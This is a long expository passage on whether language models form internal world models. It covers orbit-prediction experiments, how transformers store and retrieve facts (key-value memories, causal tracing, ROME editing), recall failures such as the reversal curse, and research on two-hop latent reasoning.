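The training setup may also help explain why the network didn't recover Newton's law. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on each other. Training therefore did little to make the network represent that mass, even though the force depends on it. When searching for a formula, Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a formula that was not Newton's.

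In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler and Newton both predicted orbits well, but that Newton's ideas "were able to generalize to new tasks".

The same study suggests that networks may group positions by which moves are legal next instead of learning the full state. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to report Othello boards, the networks often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The taxi network similarly assigns similar directions to intersections with the same legal moves. But it also distinguishes those intersections almost perfectly, so such grouping doesn't prove that a network lacks finer detail.

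Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, not labelled as forces, and asked for the remaining values. The predictions were mostly poor. Newton's law is in any physics textbook, so the models seem to have failed to recognise where it applied. The test covered only one task and five solar systems, and newer models have since overtaken these three.

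### Getting Kepler or Newton by design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the orbit network's coordinates were encoded. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token with its own random starting vector. These vectors initially carried no information about which intervals were close together, so the network had to learn from data that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501.

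The network learned position only roughly. The best linear readout from the trained token vectors explained 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as a blurry cloud. Without exact positions, a network can't calculate the distance between two bodies, and so can't calculate the force between them.

Fewer, coarser intervals make the spatial map better. In a simplified problem with a single coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained variation followed

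$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of intervals. Doubling the number of intervals makes the map about two and a half times worse unless the amount of data grows too. But very wide intervals make the predictions imprecise.

The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had found worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up as the network predicts from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added a little random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data they tried.

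Newton's law still didn't appear until the network had access to only two earlier positions. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With two, they recovered the forces better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the forces.

The reason is visible in a standard approximation for stepping an orbit forward in time. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps, $G$ the gravitational constant and $M$ the sun's mass, then

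$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the sun's pull. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next if $GM$ is known. They are not enough to fit the whole curve when the data are noisy, so a network with a short memory must rely on something like the pull. A network with a long memory can fit an ellipse through many points, which averages out their errors. The Kepler-like network indeed predicted better than the Newton-like one.

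These orbits were simpler than the original ones because Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, while the 2025 study varied it tenfold. When the mass is unknown, a network could work out the planet's velocity from two positions, but it would need at least a third to work out how strongly the sun is pulling the planet. Liu and colleagues also only read the networks' activity and didn't edit it, so they showed that ellipses or forces are easy to decode, but not that the networks calculate with them.

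### A wrong map, a misused map and a different model

A network that fails a coherence test may have a wrong map, with an internal state that is wrong in the same way as its output. None of these experiments found a clear example. The taxi networks trained on purposeful routes come closest, but they seem to lack a usable map of many intersections rather than have a wrong one. More varied routes would probably help, since every network trained on random walks had a much better map.

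The random-walk network has a good street map but sometimes loses track of its position. The evidence is that researchers can decode the streets correctly, that editing the position changes the moves, and that strengthening the position signal prevents some errors. More practice on long rides that are still far from their goal might help, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest, but a better street map would not.

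The Kepler-like network makes no mistake on the task it was trained for. An ellipse is a real regularity of the solar system, and it was the better choice for predicting a planet's next position. Relying on it would count as a failure only if someone needed the network for another purpose, such as predicting the planet's path after adding a second star. A calculation based on forces can include that star's pull, but the path would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect Newton-like networks to perform better in such unfamiliar cases but didn't test this. Training on more orbits of the usual kind would not favor a switch from ellipses to forces, because ellipses already predict those orbits.

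GPT-4 may have answered inconsistently about three people and three seats because it misjudged which arrangements were still possible, because it worked them out correctly and then lost track, or because it used some other method that works whenever a puzzle has one solution. Vafa and colleagues compared only the answers, which fit all three explanations. Researchers could settle the question for the open models in the test, such as Llama 3, because they can read and edit those models' internal activity.

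## How a stored fact is retrieved, and why retrieval fails

A coherent internal model helps only if a request brings out the right part of it. Researchers have mostly studied retrieval with single facts, such as Kilimanjaro being in Tanzania, because they know exactly what the network should output. They have a rough account of what happens when retrieval succeeds, and good evidence that a network can store a fact well enough to complete an encyclopedia entry but still answer a plain question about it incorrectly.

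### Keys and values

About two thirds of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work as memories. If $x$ is the vector that enters a layer at one position, the output is roughly

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each $k_i$ is a key (unrelated to the keys in attention), and $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches it. The function $f$ sets negative matches to zero. The layer then adds up the values $v_i$, each weighted by its key's match. If a key matches "Kilimanjaro", its value could make "Tanzania" more probable.

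To find out what real keys match, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a network trained on Wikipedia text, and collected the 25 sentence openings that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as openings that end in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to meaning, such as openings about television shows.

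Retrieval was less orderly than the word "memory" suggests. Even in the upper layers, a value's top prediction matched the word that followed its key's best example only about 3.5% of the time, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but far too low for a reliable lookup table. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. Five years later, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of what these layers do.

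### From the subject to its attribute

A prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,200 such prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, and about as many for a larger model, GPT-J. They blocked attention between chosen positions or switched off chosen layers, and measured the effect on the answer. They describe three steps by which the model retrieves the attribute.

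The first step happens at the last token of the subject, where early feed-forward layers add many of its attributes at once. When the researchers translated GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" into words, the results included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Across subjects, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

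Next, the relation reaches the last position. Blocking that position's access to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking its access to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but in higher layers, so the relation seems to arrive before information about the subject. The last position can then use the relation as a query to find which of Beats Music's attributes is its owner.

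Finally, attention extracts the matching attribute. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top-ranked word was the model's eventual answer. That word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word. For Kilimanjaro, the early layers might add Tanzania, snow, volcano and Africa, and the wording of the question would determine which one attention extracts.

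Later findings complicate this account, because some facts seem to be stored in attention as well as in the feed-forward layers. Geva and colleagues found that in about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, the parameters of an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, linked the subject to the attribute. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes heads that extract attributes of the subject regardless of the relation, heads that promote answers suited to the relation regardless of the subject, and mixed heads that depend on both. Their contributions add up. For example, one head might promote everything connected with Michael Jordan and another might promote every sport, so basketball scores highest because both promote it. The arithmetic circuits that Nikankin and colleagues studied combine overlapping rules in much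 the same way.

The steps don't always happen in this order, either. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes an attention head in the model Pythia that produced the right sport for different athletes while attending only to the words "plays the sport of". When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the athlete's name, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Information about the athlete had evidently moved to the position of those words before the head attended to them.

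The 2023 experiments covered only prompts that the models completed correctly, so they don't show which step fails when a model gives the wrong answer.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

If a fact is in particular layers, it should be possible to find it and change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to do both. Their method for finding facts, causal tracing, needs three runs of the network:

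1. In the clean run, the network completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activity at one position and layer. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that activity carried information the answer depends on.

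The researchers did this for 1,000 facts in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at the subject's last token in layer 15, a middle layer, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from feed-forward layers, which restored up to 6.6 points by themselves, compared with 1.6 for attention.

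They then tried to overwrite a fact with a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first finds the key $k_*$ that the subject produces in one middle feed-forward layer, averaged over 50 short texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" the likely answer without changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally it changes the layer's output matrix $W$ to

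$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the layer now returns Paris for the Space Needle. The update uses the matrix $C$, which describes the keys that usually occur in Wikipedia text, to change the layer's output for those keys as little as possible. On a test of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took such results as evidence that middle feed-forward layers store facts.

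*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) challenges the claim that tracing finds where a fact is stored. If it does, an edit should work best in the layer that tracing points to. Across 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the paper found almost no relationship between the tracing results and how well edits worked. At layer 6, the usual place for a ROME edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

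ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there may have been little variation left for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. Tracing predicted success somewhat better when they redesigned the edit to resemble it, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

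A successful edit to a layer shows that later layers will use a fact written there, but not that the original fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could hold a given fact equally well. More recent work makes weaker claims about location. For instance, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that lower-to-middle layers retrieve facts and upper layers reason with them as a hypothesis to test.

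### Facts that only one wording or direction can reach

Failed retrieval is hard to study with ordinary training data because nobody knows how often or in what form the data stated a fact. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by training networks on biographies of invented people, with details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They then trained the networks to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

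When each biography appeared in the pretraining data in a single wording, the networks could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the test questions, even after further training on questions. When the data described each person in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, the networks answered most questions correctly. Varying the wording for only some of the people also made facts about the others easier to extract.

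Probes suggested a reason. In networks trained on varied wordings, probes could read a person's attributes from the activity at the name. In networks trained on a single wording, they could usually read an attribute only from the activity at the words just before it. This fits the three-step account. A question supplies the person's name, which is enough to retrieve an attribute linked to the name but not one linked to a particular run of preceding words.

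Retrieval also depends on the order in which the training text presented the information. In part 3.2 of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li gave networks a person's details and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to zero whatever the prompt, unless the pretraining text had put the details before the name.

Berglund and colleagues (2023) called the same problem the "reversal curse". They trained existing models on invented statements of the form "A is B". When asked who B was, the models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. GPT-4 named the parent correctly for 79% of the questions that gave the celebrity, but named the celebrity for only 33% of those that gave the parent. Models had no such trouble when the original statement was in the prompt,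 so they can recognize that the relation works both ways.

A key-value memory could explain why a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can attach her name to the key for his without creating an entry under her name that leads to him. The tracing experiments didn't test this explanation, though, because their prompts gave the subject and left the model to supply the attribute.

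### Encoded facts and known facts

Invented biographies can't show how often this happens with real facts in large models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it. An "empty shelf" is a fact the model never stored, and a "lost key" is a stored fact it can't retrieve.

The test uses only the model's answers to decide whether a fact is encoded and whether it is known, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one task that closely resembles the original training text. It is known if the model passes all four ordinary questions about it.

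Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. The first encoding task gives the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to "along with bassist", and asks it to continue. The second gives nearly the same text but ends with a question about the bassist's name. These openings are about 100 words long.

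The four ordinary questions don't include the article. Two are direct questions, which ask for the item that comes later in the source text, Paterson. The other two are reverse questions, which ask for the band. Each direction has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in more natural language. The last four items are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking and collected more than four million graded answers. They always measured encoding without thinking, so that a model couldn't pass by working out the answer. The table shows the results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts.

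| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known, even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

*The middle two columns count only encoded facts.*

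GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they couldn't recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the benchmark's facts. Most of the small Gemma model's failures were on facts it hadn't encoded. Larger Gemma models encoded far more, but the share of facts that they encoded and couldn't recall also rose.

When the strongest models failed on rare facts, they had usually encoded the fact but failed to recall it. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking before it answered, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones.

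Rewording the WikiProfile questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with the results from the invented biographies, which depended on how the training text was worded. Real facts also tend to appear on the web in many versions, and Allen-Zhu and Li's networks did well when their training text had that variety.

The size of the gap between encoded and known facts depends partly on how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would pass all four only about 75% of the time. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for about 35% of its encoded facts but failed the direct questions for only 17%, so the gap remains with direct questions alone but is about half as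 large.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

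That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a multiple-choice question changes what the network can look up. Without options, a network asked which band Bobby Paterson formed has to get from Paterson to the band. When "Love and Money" is one of the options, the network can start from the band and find Paterson among its members, which is the direction it learned. It would then pick the right option without any link from Paterson to the band. The result does show that the network can use the stored fact for more than completing the passage it learned it from.

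Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a similar gap by looking inside three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measure knowledge by how well a scoring method separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

One method scores an answer by the probability that the model would produce it. Another uses a linear probe, trained on other facts to tell from the network's activity whether an answer is correct. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than every method based on the model's output probabilities, the model is said to have hidden knowledge.

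One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The researchers paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, for eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, for a $K$ of 0.375, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

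Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best output-based method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

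Here too the researchers had to supply the answer before the probe could identify it as correct, so the network could look up facts about Volvo Buses as well as about the B58. Ranking a supplied answer correctly is therefore weaker evidence of a retrievable fact than producing the answer. But the right answer scored better against the wrong ones inside the network than in the output, which is hard to reconcile with the view that wrong answers always come from missing knowledge.

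### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when the question doesn't take several steps of logic, such as who played bass in a band. Models built for thinking used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but not recalled directly, but less than 20% of the facts that they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking mainly helps to find stored facts. The comparison isn't perfect, since a fact that a model failed to encode is probably also harder to infer from other things it has stored.

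They also considered whether thinking just makes answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. In the models built for thinking, it made answers more consistently right. In the Gemma models, which wrote out their reasoning only because they were prompted to, it produced more occasional successes but less consistency.

To find out why thinking helps models recall facts, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with other text. They first used the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original thinking. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter even when the text adds no information. On the first set, the benefit declined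 after about 2,000 tokens of filler, and filler never did as well as real thinking.

The content of the thinking accounted for much of the rest. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. This worked much better than filler of the same length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model gave a wrong name. When it could think, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly without thinking when the researchers gave it that list with the tenth king removed.

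False facts can mislead the model in the same way. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the model's thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. The model makes more errors in both its thinking and its answers on difficult questions, which explains part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

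*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't reason as well as they could to recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

### A stored fact or a stored string

A sceptic could say that Calderon and colleagues' encoding test shows only that a model has memorised a passage. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks would have passed it, because they could complete a biography that they had seen in only one wording, but they couldn't answer questions about the person. On this view, some of the "lost keys", which are counted as facts the model stored but can't retrieve, are only memorised strings of words.

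Both encoding tasks leave the model open to this objection, because both keep the source passage. The passage may also help simply by naming the other members of Love and Money, which narrows down who the bassist could be, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

The objection doesn't apply to every lost key. For 40% to 50% of the facts that the larger models didn't know without thinking, they failed only the reverse questions. They answered both direct questions correctly without the passage, including one in natural wording, which a memorised string wouldn't explain.

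For facts that models also fail to recall when asked directly, the best evidence comes from giving them a much smaller hint, only the first token of the right answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ordinary questions on 16 open models. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. If these models had stored the answers only as parts of longer passages, one token after a bare question should rarely have been enough.

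However, a first token also provides information about the answer. A model that knows the names of many bassists could make a good guess from "Bob". The hint helped more when the first token was longer, and it helped little in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong beginnings of the same type to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right ones more confidently. Reasoning alone could also correct most of the errors that the hint corrected.

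A model that answers correctly after thinking may still have stored the fact as a string of text, because it can recover the answer by writing out something close to the original. This seems to happen with the list of Nepal's kings, which the model recites until it reaches the tenth. People do the same when they run through the alphabet to find the letter after Q.

A more direct test would be to reword the Wikipedia passage, keep the same clues, and see whether the model can still complete it. If it can, it had stored something other than the wording. The distinction would matter little to someone who only wants the name of a king and can wait for the model to recite the list, but it matters more when a question uses the fact as one step towards something else and the model has to answer at once.

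## Combining stored facts without writing out the steps

The question about the currency of Kilimanjaro's country is a two-hop question. One fact links Kilimanjaro to Tanzania, and another links Tanzania to the shilling. The question doesn't name Tanzania, which researchers call the bridge entity. A model that answers "the shilling" without first writing "Tanzania" has either combined the two facts inside the network or reached the answer without using the link through Tanzania.

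Two-hop questions are a better test of whether a network uses an internal model than questions about single facts, because the answer may never have appeared in training. Suppose a network knows 20 facts about each of 2,000 things, and each fact links that thing to another of the 2,000. That makes 40,000 facts but 800,000 two-hop questions. A network that memorised the answers would have to store all 800,000, while one that could combine its facts would need only the 40,000.

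### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant that Anthropic released in October 2024, used a bridge entity when it completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

To trace the steps, the researchers built a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million features and tracked how the features affected one another. Each feature is rarely active, and many have a recognisable meaning. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more probable.

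The substitute only approximates the real model, so the researchers checked the result by editing the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original run and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

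A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, though the model seems to have one too, since Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that a production model can combine two stored facts internally, but not that it usually does.

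### Ways around the bridge

A model may answer a multi-step question correctly through a shortcut that skips the intermediate fact. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it could correctly answer the United States without knowing the year, because Johansson is American and the United States is a common answer to many kinds of questions.

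To guard against shortcuts, researchers can leave out questions whose A and C may have appeared together in the training text. They can also look for the bridge between A and C inside the network. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues found an internal representation of the bridge when a model reasoned through it, but not when it took a shortcut. Performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when shortcuts were unavailable, so scores from tests without such controls are hard to interpret.

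An easier control is to delete part of the question. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used it in *Hopping Too Late* on 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If a model also said "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions. The control can't catch every shortcut, because a model may have memorised the answer to the full question and still fail on the shortened versions.

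### A bridge that forms too late

Biran and colleagues studied why models fail at questions that combine two facts they know. For six models from the Llama and Pythia families, they collected questions that a model answered wrongly even though it could supply each fact when asked separately. For example, a model might fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" even though it could name John Lennon as the performer and could also name Lennon's spouse.

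To search for the bridge, they took the vector at the word "Imagine" from some layer and inserted it into a second prompt, which listed names with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector contained the bridge. This method found the bridge for 41% to 78% of the questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The bridge appeared in the early layers, at the last word of A, and the final answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. This order is expected if the model uses the first fact to find the second.

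The order of events suggests that the process can fail when the bridge forms too late. Facts are stored in particular layers, and a vector passes through each layer only once. If "John Lennon" forms after the layers that could supply his spouse, the network can no longer look her up. In the smaller Llama 3 model, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. But the delay was much smaller in some models, and in two of the six the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

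Better evidence comes from an intervention called back-patching. The researchers saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted the vector at an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures.

A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 possible pairs. The figures therefore measure how many failures could be repaired in principle, and a few repairs may have been luck. Still, the edit added no new information, so for those questions the network already contained what it needed, but in layers that had run before the bridge was available.

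### Facts practised in combination and facts seen alone

Nobody knows which combinations of facts appeared in a commercial model's training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, controlled this by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on a made-up world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, all written in arbitrary symbols. The training data stated every fact on its own and also included 273,600 two-hop examples built from only 95% of the facts. Those facts are called "practised" here, and the remaining 5% "isolated".

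The researchers then tested the network on pairs of facts it had never seen combined. It eventually got every pair of practised facts right. Later in training, it also improved on pairs with an isolated fact followed by a practised one. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, whether or not the first fact was practised. The network could state the isolated fact when asked directly, but couldn't use it as a second step.

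Zhang and colleagues swapped representations of the bridge between runs to find out what had changed when the network succeeded. In the Kilimanjaro example, this would mean taking the vector for Tanzania from a run on "the country of the Serengeti" and putting it into the run on Kilimanjaro. If the answer is still the shilling, the network represents Tanzania in much the same way in both runs.

Early in training, these swaps usually made the network's answer wrong. Swaps with vectors from practised facts began to work as the network learned to combine new pairs of practised facts. Swaps with vectors from isolated facts began to work later, when the network also began to answer questions that start from an isolated fact. Random noise in the same place also made the answer wrong, so the network depended on the vector. Combining facts therefore seems to require a shared representation of the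 bridge, which is close to what a coherent world model would have.

The upper layers must also be able to use that common representation. When the network is asked directly for Tanzania's currency, the lower layers find the shilling and the upper layers only have to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues found that, for direct questions, a simple linear formula almost perfectly predicted the final vector from the one at layer 5. The formula did noticeably worse for two-hop questions, in which the upper layers have to look something up. Training on an isolated fact therefore teaches the lower layers to retrieve it but teaches the upper layers very little.

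If this is right, the network needs a second copy of the fact about Tanzania's currency, stored in its upper layers, before it can use that fact as a second step. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, with internal vectors as input instead of symbols. Accuracy on both failing tests rose substantially, although this extra training included no two-hop examples.

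### Running the same layers twice

A looped network does not need two copies of a fact. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so the network in effect runs the same four layers twice. The first pass maps Kilimanjaro to Tanzania. The second takes Tanzania as its input and can retrieve the currency from the same parameters used to answer a direct question about Tanzania's currency.

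The table shows how this changed the results. The last column gives results for a looped network trained on ordinary-language questions built from real Wikidata facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped, symbols | Looped, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
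| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

The network's internal vector for a bridge also came to resemble the vector it forms when it reads the bridge's name. Their similarity rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. A looped version of a Llama-style network did worse on the hardest symbolic test, scoring 54%.

With different training data, a standard transformer without a loop can also learn to combine facts it has only seen alone. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) restated each single fact with a meaningless symbol in front, which moved the fact to the position that the second step occupies in a two-hop question. The network then learned to combine the isolated facts perfectly. It failed to do so when only those facts were restated, and it failed at all two-hop questions when the data contained no worked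 combinations. It apparently needs a link between the isolated facts and others that it has practised combining. The main experiments used only 200 entities, and ordinary web text doesn't put such symbols in front of facts.

The same failure appears in ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in pretraining sentences that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. After further training on questions, the best version correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people who had appeared in the combined sentences. It answered at most 2% of two-hop questions about people who had appeared only in plain biographies, although it answered up to 97% of the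 single-fact questions about them.

Sentences that gave both the friend's name and birthday didn't help by themselves. The model needed practice at leaving the name out. Even the 76% may overstate its ability, since the model had already seen facts about those people combined during pretraining. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

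Much larger models show a similar pattern after fine-tuning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this is because the model may have combined the real fact with others many times during pretraining. For example, if a model learns in fine-tuning that an invented climber comes from Tanzania, the second step uses a fact about Tanzania that it learned in pretraining.

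### Why the results on larger models seem to conflict

For part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that included the invented biographies, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of web text. The two-hop test consisted of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

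Almost every model scored within five points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. When the prompt stated the year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model found it at least 99% of the time. The models failed at combining two facts that were both in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how well they retrieve facts from their weights.

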